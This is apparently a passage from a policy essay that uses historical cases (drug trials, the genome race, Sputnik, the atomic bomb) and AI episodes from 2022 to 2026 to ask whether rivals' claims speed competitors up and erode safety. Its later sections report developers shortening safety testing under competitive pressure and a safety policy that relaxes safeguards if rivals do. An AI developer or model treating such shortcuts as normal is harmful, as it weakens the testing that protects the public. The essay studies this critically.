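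Patents also make it safer for a drug firm to wait for a competitor's results, because it keeps the rights to its molecule, though waiting uses up some of the patent's term. An AI developer has no comparable protection and may lose customers within months if it pauses. Regular disclosure of results is therefore less likely to slow AI developers than it was to slow drug firms, unless AI developers have some other reason to wait.

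The drug regulator limits how much a firm can skimp on testing. A firm that hears of a competitor's success can recruit patients faster or open more sites, but it still can't sell the drug without evidence that satisfies the regulator. AI developers are much freer to decide how long to test a model and what counts as good enough. If drug firms kept their safety standards under pressure, that would be weak evidence that AI developers would too. Structural biologists are a better comparison on this point, since they largely decide for themselves when to stop checking.

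Drug trials also move slowly, which makes the effects of news easier to see. The median Phase 2 trial lasts two years, and Krieger notes that events affecting many projects at once are rare apart from trial results. AI developers, by contrast, hear several major claims in a typical month. Hsu and colleagues also had 24,608 yearly observations of drug projects, far more than a handful of AI developers could provide. Even with full access to AI developers' records, researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of a single claim.

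Of the findings from the drug industry, the effect of shared technology is the most likely to apply to AI. Drug firms responded most strongly to failures of drugs that resembled their own in both technology and market, and the leading AI developers have similar technology and compete in similar markets.

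## Earlier programmes launched in answer to a rival's claim

Drug-trial records show what firms did after a competitor's news, but not what their managers were thinking. Large public programmes leave fuller records, including parliamentary debates, testimony and memoirs. Japan's plan for intelligent computers, Celera's plan to sequence the human genome, and the Soviet Union's first satellite and its boasts about missiles all came shortly before big new efforts by rivals. By contrast, the United States raced to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War even though Germany had made no public claims about one.

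People remember these cases because a rival responded, so the cases can't show how often claims provoke rivals. Suppose rivals respond to 10 claims out of 100, and historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the 90 that rivals ignored. Readers would find 12 cases and see a response in 9 of them (75%), although the true rate is 10%. The cases are more useful for seeing how a response comes about and what else contributed to it.

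### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would both reason and calculate. It had no new machine to show, but according to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the foreign officials who came to hear about the plan concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computer products.

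By the time the project wound down in 1992, Japan had spent $400 million and missed many of its goals, according to a New York Times report that San José State University reproduces. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to achieve machine intelligence. That was two and a half times what Japan spent. Among Japan's other rivals, the European Commission set up a programme called ESPRIT, and a group of American companies formed a joint research venture.

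Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which the industry secretary, Patrick Jenkin, announced in April 1983. It would cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay about £200 million. Jenkin said the programme was a response to mounting concern in the industry about overseas competition, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. He also told MPs that the £200 million would come from existing allocations, so the headline figure overstates how much the government stepped up its effort.

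Britain also copied Japan's approach to organising research. Jenkin said other countries had been better at combining collaboration in the laboratory with competition in the market. Companies in the Alvey programme had to share results with their project partners.

These programmes offer little evidence about safety margins, but they show how competition can affect the quality of a plan. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, knew that promising specific military applications would sell the American programme to Congress. According to a blog post, *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019), the promises won over Congress but worked less well for running research. The programme never achieved machine intelligence. British ministers were more careful. The committee that designed the Alvey programme wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but Jenkin insisted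 on 50% so that companies would have a real stake in the results. When an opposition MP complained that the government had taken eight months to respond to the committee, Jenkin declined to apologise for consulting hundreds of companies first.

Japan's announcement was one of several reasons for the American programme, and perhaps not the main one. Many of the programme's veterans believed it began because advances in chips and computer design had made it worth trying. Roland also points to the Reagan administration's military build-up and to the Falklands War, which showed how vulnerable industrial powers were to "smart" weapons. The blog post quotes Roland's judgement that Congress was "more exercised" by the Japanese project than the administration or computer scientists were. DARPA's managers probably wanted the programme anyway, and the news from Japan helped them get the money.

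### Celera and the public genome project

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort that began in 1990, aimed to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, which made the sequencing machines that nearly all the genome laboratories used, announced that they would sequence the human genome themselves. Their new company, which became Celera, promised a "substantially complete" genome in 2001. Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998) put the cost at $300 million. Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to the company and sequence the mouse instead, but the project continued its work on the human genome.

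Celera largely kept its promise about speed, but newspapers compared it misleadingly with the public project. John Sulston, who directed the project's main British laboratory, the Sanger Centre, points out in *The Common Thread* (2002) that the public target of 2005 was for a finished sequence, with every possible gap closed and 99.99% accuracy. Celera planned to stop at what scientists now call a draft.

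Celera's method was to break the whole genome into random fragments, read them, and have computers reassemble them from their overlaps. The public project first mapped larger pieces of DNA, so it knew roughly where each fragment belonged. About half of human DNA consists of repeats, so an unmapped fragment may seem to fit in many places. In June 1998 the geneticist Maynard Olson told Congress to expect "catastrophic problems" and 100,000 serious gaps from Celera's method.

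Sulston considers Olson's prediction accurate. In *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter* (2000), Venter argued that Celera's success with the fruit fly genome had disproved it. Celera's published human genome doesn't settle who was right, because the company also used its rival's data. According to *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), Celera read enough DNA to cover the genome 5.1 times and added public data equivalent to another 2.9 times.

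The public project revised its timetable twice in the ten months after Celera's announcement:

| Date of plan | Target for a draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | None | 2005, or sooner if possible |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |

The project announced its draft in June 2000 and finished in April 2003, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

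Officials didn't publicly attribute these changes to Celera. Collins (1998), in *The Human Genome Project*, told Congress that the two efforts "should not be seen as engaged in a race". Collins directed the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American side. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) describes the September targets as the product of a year and a half of planning. But more than a year into that planning, and after Celera's announcement, the project's advisers were still recommending a 2005 target. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* attributes the March 1999 change to experience gained in pilot projects.

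Bob Waterston, who ran one of the largest American sequencing centres, later gave two reasons for the acceleration: better machines and Celera's announcement. Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Waterston illustrated the second with a large photograph of a scowling Venter. It is hard to say which mattered more, because Celera's partner was also selling the new machines to the public laboratories. Sulston describes the pressure as largely political, because American scientists feared that Congress would stop paying for a project that looked slow. Waterston had proposed something like the draft-first plan more than three years earlier, so Celera's announcement seems to have won support for an existing idea.

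The most dramatic response was only partly a reaction to the rival's claim. On May 13, 1998, days after news of Venter's company broke, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, promised the Sanger Centre another £110 million to sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. BioWorld called this a direct challenge to the company. But Sulston had prepared the bid long before hearing of the company, and only scrawled a point about it at the bottom of his notes. Michael Morgan, who worked on the bid at the Trust, at first feared that the governors would reject it because they might see no reason to pay for something a company was about to do. They approved it partly because they wanted to keep the genome out of private hands.

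The public project kept its final standard but postponed meeting it. In late May 1998 its leaders agreed, over strong objections, to a rapid first pass that would read each stretch of DNA perhaps three times instead of the usual six. Walgate reported in *Public or private?* that only 24% of the genome had reached 99.99% accuracy when they announced the draft in June 2000. Venter, whose company was competing with the project, had already warned Congress that it might be sacrificing quality for credit. The published draft had about 150,000 gaps, but the scientists went back to finish the work, and *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) reports only 341.

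Celera also did less checking than it had planned. The Washington Times (2000) reported Collins's complaint that the company had checked its data three times instead of the promised ten. Celera replied that its technology worked better than expected, which made many of the planned steps unnecessary. That may well be true, but a company in a hurry would also have reason to say it.

One group of scientists let Celera take over most of its work. Gerry Rubin's team in Berkeley had sequenced 20 million of the fruit fly's 120 million letters when Venter offered to do the rest as a collaboration. Rubin saw that he couldn't compete and agreed at once, provided the data became public. He wanted the sequence and didn't much mind who produced it, so enmity, in the safety models' sense, was low. It was high for the human genome, because the project's leaders thought that losing would put the genome under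 private control.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Unlike Japan's plan or Celera's, this was a demonstrated achievement. The United States knew that the Soviets had a satellite programme but had underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After Sputnik, he gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958 on an Army rocket from a separate programme.

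The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", a remark that Emery-Xu and colleagues date to the same month as Sputnik. The boast was a wild exaggeration. The US Air Force expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but in 1961 they had 4 and the United States had 40.

The effect of Khrushchev's boast is hard to separate from that of Sputnik, which made the boast easier to believe. The Air Force also had reason to overestimate Soviet missile numbers, since high estimates helped to justify American missiles, many of which it would operate. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958, so its programme must have been well under way before Khrushchev spoke.

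False beliefs about Soviet strength explain only part of the build-up. American officials learned in 1961 that their estimates were wrong, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. By then the wider Cold War and the momentum of a large programme were reason enough to continue.

There is as little evidence about safety for the space race as for the missile build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues class the space race as high-risk, but they give no evidence that the Americans dropped tests to catch up. The failed launch in December might have happened anyway.

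### The atomic bomb

American scientists began work on the atomic bomb without any German claim to answer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission, though the Americans began to conceal theirs around 1940. By 1942 the estimates were accurate enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was costing 0.4% of the country's GDP.

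The Americans knew much less about Germany's progress, which was in fact slight. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". This fits the models in which each team knows only its own capability and may cut precautions without hearing anything from its rivals.

The main evidence about safety is that the physicist Edward Teller feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to press ahead partly to uncertainty about Germany. That may explain the early haste, but not the July 1945 test, which took place two months after Germany surrendered, while the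 United States was still at war with Japan.

Secrecy doesn't always sustain a race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it avoided a race because rivals didn't know how far it had got. But the superpowers already had thousands of warheads and little reason to match a handful of South African ones. AI developers' position is closer to that of the Manhattan Project's scientists. They know that their competitors are trying to build stronger systems, so a competitor's silence is unlikely to reassure them.

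### Plans that predate the news

The quickest responses in these cases relied on work that had begun before the rival's claim. The Wellcome Trust could decide within days because it already had a detailed bid, and the United States could launch a satellite within four months because it already had the rockets. Britain had to design the Alvey programme first, and took more than a year to announce it. A fast response is therefore weak evidence that a claim created a project, though the claim may have brought the project forward or helped it get funding.

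Supporters of these programmes often had to persuade someone else to fund them, and a rival's claim gave them a good argument. AI developers that depend on outside investors can use the same argument. The developer and its investors then have reasons to describe the spending as a response to the rival, even if the developer had already planned it.

The genome project also suggests that a standard set in advance can hold up during a race. Its leaders had committed to 99.99% accuracy before Celera appeared, so everyone could see how far the draft fell short. A developer with no such standard could cut its testing after a rival's claim and still call it complete.

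## What AI developers did after rivals' claims, 2022 to 2026

AI developers keep their training schedules and computing budgets mostly secret, whereas the genome project's leaders published their targets, so anyone could see when the targets changed. Evidence about how AI developers react to one another comes from leaked memos, interviews, company accounts and occasional frank announcements, which is enough to examine five episodes.

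To judge whether a claim caused a rival's response, it helps to ask whether the rival said so, whether its staffing, computing power or schedule changed, and whether it had already planned the response. Earlier plans are the hardest to check. The table starts with the episode where the evidence of causation is strongest.

| Episode | Did the rival say that the claim moved it? | What changed | Did the plan come first? |
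|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI after the Millennium Prize rumours, September 2026 | Yes, publicly | AI agents started work within about a day | Apparently not, but a strong new model was already in training |
| Google after ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Yes, in internal memos | Teams moved, and Google announced a chatbot within about ten weeks | Partly, since Google had already built a chatbot |
| OpenAI after Gemini 3, late 2025 | Partly, in a leaked memo | Staff moved to ChatGPT, and other projects waited | Yes for the next model, apparently not for the staff moves |
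| OpenAI after DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Yes, publicly | Little that outsiders could confirm | Yes for the release that followed |
| OpenAI after Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No known statement | More users got access to cybersecurity tools | Yes, the programme began in February |

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, under the Navier–Stokes equations, speed up without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

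On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium problems. Sam Altman later wrote that the rumours had credited Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems. The agents could run code and message one another. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, one group had a proof that the fluid can break down.

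Counting back 88 hours from any time that Saturday gives a start between the morning of September 1 and the morning of September 2, so OpenAI had agents running within about a day of hearing the rumour. Tristan Buckmaster, the New York University mathematician whose work led to the rumour, says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after hearing of that work. The link between the news and the response is closer here than in any other episode.

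The rumour explains the start of the effort better than its size. OpenAI began by spreading its agents over many problems, including some that it considered easier. One of these was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the company. OpenAI moved agents off the other Millennium problems only after this, and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI's own result had prompted this concentrated push, which lasted less than two days if the Euler group started at the beginning of the effort.

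The attempt was also cheap by the standards of a leading developer. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. A cost of $5 million, for example, would be one twenty-thousandth of the extra $100 billion that Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI was counting on raising in late 2025. In research race models, low cost is one of the conditions that favour acting on doubtful news.

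OpenAI names a second cause, a new internal model that had been in training since August 28 and was outperforming all its predecessors on the company's tests. Sébastien Bubeck, one of the researchers involved, says the company wanted to test this improvement. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI would surely have tried such a model on famous problems before long. The rumour probably brought the attempt forward by days or weeks, and the attempt might well have failed without the model.

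The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had shown that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes itself until it contacted them on September 6, after finishing its own proof. The prospect of coming second apparently did not deter OpenAI, perhaps because it mainly wanted to find out what its model could do.

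The rumour may also have been wrong about who was ahead. Buckmaster says the work was a personal collaboration with no official involvement from his employer or Alpöge's, and the two men used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Bubeck says that Alpöge's posts on X led OpenAI to think it was at least partly an Anthropic project, and that the pair had admitted using Anthropic's internal models. OpenAI was thus responding to a supposed claim by Anthropic, which had not announced anything as a company.

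### The dispute over method and credit

Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI got a hint about the method has some support. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI and said its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

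A similar method is weak evidence of a leak because the main idea was already public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of smooth flows, with an outside force driving the fluid. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, though only with a force too irregular to satisfy the prize rules. OpenAI's agents could have found the method without a hint, since they could read a stored copy of the internet. The company also says it assigned all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups, and two of those versions allow an outside force.

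An indirect route through training data is harder to rule out. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. OpenAI says it did not look up any specific user's data to solve the problem, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. TNW points out that the dispute would be easier to settle if people knew which products and plans the pair had used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

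Rivalry between the companies also complicated the announcement. OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint release that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from his own work, but says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck also says he wanted to let the two mathematicians try the internal model, but didn't know how to give a competitor's employee access. He has apologised for asking Buckmaster, on a call, why he would ruin his career.

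Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried as well. They had planned to keep working on a more elegant write-up, but moved their release forward when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. They published just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". A computer had already verified their Euler proof in August, so haste hurt readability more than correctness. They had more to lose than OpenAI by publishing second, which may be why they rushed.

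The episode is much weaker evidence about how developers train and release their models. OpenAI began training the new model four days before the rumour and was still training it when it announced the proof. During the effort, it gave the agents a more fully trained version as soon as one was available, but that version came from training already under way. OpenAI doesn't report moving a release date. In the same announcement, it said that building steerable and accountable AI "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

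### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, citing a memo and an audio recording, reported in the New York Times in December that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments until a conference it expected to hold in May, to help develop and release AI products. One AI team was asked in a later memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023), which cites CNBC. On February 6, Pichai announced a test launch of Google's own chatbot, Bard (Fortune, 2023).

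Google moved staff quickly, and its managers explained why, but the company did not have to invent a chatbot. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that had become famous the previous summer when Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed it was sentient. Google researchers had also developed ChatGPT's core technology, so the company can't have learned much from ChatGPT about whether a chatbot was technically possible.

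Google learned from OpenAI's release of a chatbot that people wanted one and would put up with its mistakes. Before then, Google had good reasons to wait. Chatbots invent facts and can produce offensive text, which could damage an established company's reputation more than a newcomer's. A chatbot that answers questions directly also gives people less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. Once OpenAI offered a chatbot to everyone, Google could no longer protect that revenue by waiting.

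In October 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* also quotes him as saying that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT appeared, that releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk, and that he was excited because "I knew the window had shifted". If he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by months at most. He had an obvious interest in playing down how unprepared Google was, but his account is plausible because Google already had LaMDA.

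His estimate covers only the first chatbot. Pichai also mentions starting Gemini, Google's later family of models, and merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. These were larger commitments than Bard, but they are harder to trace to ChatGPT because Google had been investing in its own chips, research teams and models for years.

The accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet (2024), show no immediate surge in investment. Its capital spending, which includes offices as well as data centres and servers, was lower in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same period of 2022.

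| Alphabet's spending | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, January to September | $23.9 billion | $21.2 billion | −11% |
| Capital spending, October to December | $7.6 billion | $11.0 billion | +45% |
| Research and development, full year | $39.5 billion | $45.4 billion | +15% |

The jump at the end of 2023 may have been a delayed response to ChatGPT, since data centres take a long time to plan and build. It may equally have come from cloud customers' demand or changes in project timing. Google may also have shifted spending from ordinary servers to AI chips, and so invested more in AI even while it spent less overall.

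The rise in research spending includes $1.7 billion in charges for laying off staff and giving up office space. Without those charges, research spending rose by 11%, while Alphabet's revenue grew by 9%. The underlying increase was probably somewhat larger than that, because Alphabet also began spreading the cost of its servers over six years instead of four, which reduced reported costs across the company. The number of employees fell by almost 8,000. For most of that first year, Google seems to have responded mainly by giving people different work.

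The effect of the news about OpenAI's technical progress cannot be separated from the effect of ChatGPT as a product. ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, and in January 2023 Microsoft, which competes with Google in web search, invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Google would have had to react to both even if ChatGPT had revealed no such progress.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years later, OpenAI had the popular product to defend. Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and on December 1 Altman declared his own "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the memo, reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents. PPC Land reports that he also encouraged staff to change teams temporarily and announced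 daily calls for those responsible for ChatGPT.

Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to adapt better to individual users, and to answer a wider range of questions. He was willing to slow work on agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, to make these improvements to a consumer product. Competition in this case seems to have diverted people, at least for a while, from the kind of powerful and poorly understood system that many worry AI races will speed up. This resembles Kim and Poggi's fall-back strategy, with long-term research giving way to the next product.

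Gemini 3 was probably not the only reason for the memo. The Gemini app had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, helped by an image generator that Google released in August. According to preliminary figures in Fortune (2025), visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose 14% to 1.35 billion. Gemini 3 was available for less than half of November, so its launch can explain only part of that month's change. OpenAI also appeared to be losing business customers. A report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of that market at 27% and Google's at 21%.

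OpenAI also faced pressure from investors. It was spending heavily, expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year, and needed subscriptions to keep growing to satisfy the investors it hoped to raise money from. This made delaying advertising costly, because ads would have brought in new income.

In the memo, Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. This is poor evidence that Gemini 3 led OpenAI to build the model, because a model due three weeks after Gemini 3's launch must have been well advanced before then. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) also lists a new flagship reasoning model among the projects on OpenAI's roadmap. OpenAI may still have chosen the release date in response to Gemini 3, which could have affected how long it tested the model.

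The staff moves are better evidence. A company has little reason to interrupt other projects and hold daily calls if everything is going to plan, so something had changed OpenAI's priorities. The memo doesn't show how much of the change was due to Gemini 3 and how much to the loss of users.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. About a week later, Altman called it impressive in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Taken at face value, the post is a direct admission that a rival's release had changed OpenAI's timetable.

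OpenAI's next release after Altman promised to bring releases forward came on its existing schedule. The company launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on January 31, having said in December that it would arrive around the end of January. Altman may have had other products in mind. But such a promise is also a good way to reassure customers and investors, and a company can make it without changing its plans.

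DeepSeek was one of several competitors catching up with OpenAI. By February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Alphabet, Meta and others had closed OpenAI's early lead after spending tens of billions of dollars, so OpenAI had reason to hurry before R1 appeared. DeepSeek had also published how it trained R1, which let other developers copy its techniques. If they then improved their own models faster, it might have been because of those techniques, whether or not they felt any need to catch up.

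R1 ranks above the Mythos warning only because Altman said publicly that R1 would affect OpenAI's releases, not because of the stir it caused on the stock market.

### OpenAI after the Mythos warning

Of these episodes, Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 best matches the fear that a safety warning will speed up a rival, but it also has the least evidence of a response. The main possible response was OpenAI's expansion of a cybersecurity access programme that it had started about two months earlier.

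OpenAI may have expanded its programme to help defenders, to win customers who couldn't get access to Mythos, or both. Either way, the expansion wouldn't count as acceleration in Ding's model, because admitting more people to an existing programme doesn't require a new AI model.

Even good records of OpenAI's behaviour would not settle whether warnings generally speed rivals up. In Ding's model, a developer with a valuable lead that a rival could still close has the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so it is more likely to keep a dangerous finding to itself. A rival that understands this treats a published warning as weaker evidence of progress than the same finding from a randomly chosen developer. Under a wide range of assumptions, the rival then speeds up after some warnings but not others. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced developers would keep quiet that chasing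 those who still published would no longer be worthwhile. The model is therefore consistent with a rival either speeding up or not after any single warning.

### Rivals that seem to have done nothing

Companies rarely announce that they heard a claim and changed nothing, so examples are hard to find. The Millennium Prize rumours offer one of the better comparisons. Bubeck describes them as viral, so other developers presumably heard them too, yet OpenAI is the only one known to have launched an attempt because of them. Others may have tried and failed without publicising it. They may also have thought their models too weak, which would support OpenAI's statement that its new model mattered as well as the rumours.

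Lemoine's claim in the summer of 2022 that Google's LaMDA was sentient could also have intensified racing. It was false, but it attracted enormous attention, and a competitor could have taken it as a sign that Google had an unusually good chatbot. No other developer is known to have declared an emergency over it. A few months later Google declared one over ChatGPT, although by Grant and Metz's account it had already built a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. The comparison is loose because the companies had different businesses to protect, but the reactions may also have differed because Google's customers could use ChatGPT, while LaMDA was mostly unavailable to the public.

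If rivals respond mainly to products that can take their customers, most claims about unreleased systems should have little effect. The Navier–Stokes case is an unusual exception, because the rumour concerned a specific task that OpenAI could attempt at once, with a model it already had, for a small part of its budget. Rivals can't respond this way to most claims about hidden capabilities.

### Computing investment was already rising

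An increase in a developer's computing investment after a rival's claim would also be weak evidence of a response unless it was larger than the increase expected without the claim. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a developer whose purchases kept pace with the industry would buy about 26% more computing power each quarter than in the last, whatever its rivals announced.

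Competition may help drive the trend, so subtracting the trend may also remove part of competition's effect. Developers that expect their rivals to keep improving have reason to order more chips every year, and a steady supply of impressive claims could sustain that expectation without any single claim causing a visible jump. Epoch AI puts growth at roughly sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch. That is consistent with ChatGPT setting off a burst of investment, but it doesn't show how much of the burst came from rivalry and how much from the discovery that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use a chatbot.

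Growth has been steadier since 2024, so a large, lasting jump across the industry after R1, Gemini 3 or Mythos is unlikely. A smaller jump at a single company could easily not show up in the data. The Navier–Stokes effort certainly wouldn't, because it cost only a few million dollars and must have run on computing power that OpenAI already had, since the agents started within about a day.

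## Whether rivals' claims have shortened safety testing or loosened safety rules

A developer that speeds up usually has to buy chips, move staff or launch early, which outsiders can often see, but one that cuts back on testing may leave no trace. The best evidence would be records of how long each model spent in testing, how many people worked on its safety, and what it had to pass before release. Developers rarely publish these, so outsiders rely on what staff tell journalists, late or missing safety reports, and changes to published rules.

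All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Testing can take less time because software now does work that people used to do. A company may have run tests without writing them up, or relaxed a threshold because it learned that a danger was smaller than it had feared. Even a real cut in testing counts as a response to a rival's claim only if evidence links the two, such as a memo or a launch date that moved after the news.

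### Google's safety reviews after ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT comes closest to meeting that standard. Google moved staff onto new AI products, including people from Trust and Safety, who normally work to protect users from harm. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google also planned to fast-track approval of AI products and reconsider how much risk to accept in releasing them. That April, Bloomberg reported that an executive in charge of AI ethics reviews had overruled members of her team who thought Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, and said they had approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

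Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google had moved safety staff, planned quicker reviews and released a chatbot over internal objections. This is about as direct a link to a rival as outsiders can hope to find. It is harder to say whether Google became too careless, because users had shown that they would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, and Google could reasonably tolerate more of them. The harms in question were also mild compared with some that developers now test for, such as help with cyberattacks. And Google was responding to a product on the market, not to a claim about an unreleased system.

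### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish their tests for catastrophic risks in about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

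In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had given staff nine days for safety tests because they wanted to launch the model before Google's conference. It also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

If that account is right, OpenAI shortened its testing to compete for attention with whatever Google might announce at its upcoming conference, not in response to a claim Google had already made. The race models omit this kind of competition because the firms in them compete for a discovery. A conference date is public long in advance and doesn't move, so if a model is finished late, testing is the easiest stage left to shorten.

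Similar reports followed in 2025. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days for safety reviews, down from months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its safety framework that April, shortly after reports of the shorter reviews.

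Both accounts could be true. A company that automates its tests can run more of them in less time, since software can repeat a known test thousands of times in an afternoon. But finding a danger that nobody thought to test for requires people who have weeks to try things, and automation shortens that work less.

The Financial Times' sources blamed competitive pressure from several companies rather than any one announcement. DeepSeek's R1 may have contributed, since Altman had promised to bring releases forward because of it less than three months earlier. But OpenAI had compressed its testing of GPT-4o eight months before R1 appeared, so R1 can't have started the trend.

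Some safety reports also came late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report about six weeks later. A late report means that customers were using the model before outsiders could check how it had been tested, but it doesn't prove that the tests were late or thin.

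Nobody has linked these delays to a particular rival's claim, and timing alone could not prove a link, because claims are so frequent. If rivals make three major claims a month at random times, there is a 75% chance that at least one falls in the two weeks before any given release.

### Rules with an exception for competitors

The leading developers have published policies that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a process for updating the policy. Public commitments should make it harder for a company to lower its standards quietly, much as they did for the genome project. But some of these policies make the standard depend on what competitors do.

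OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

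- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
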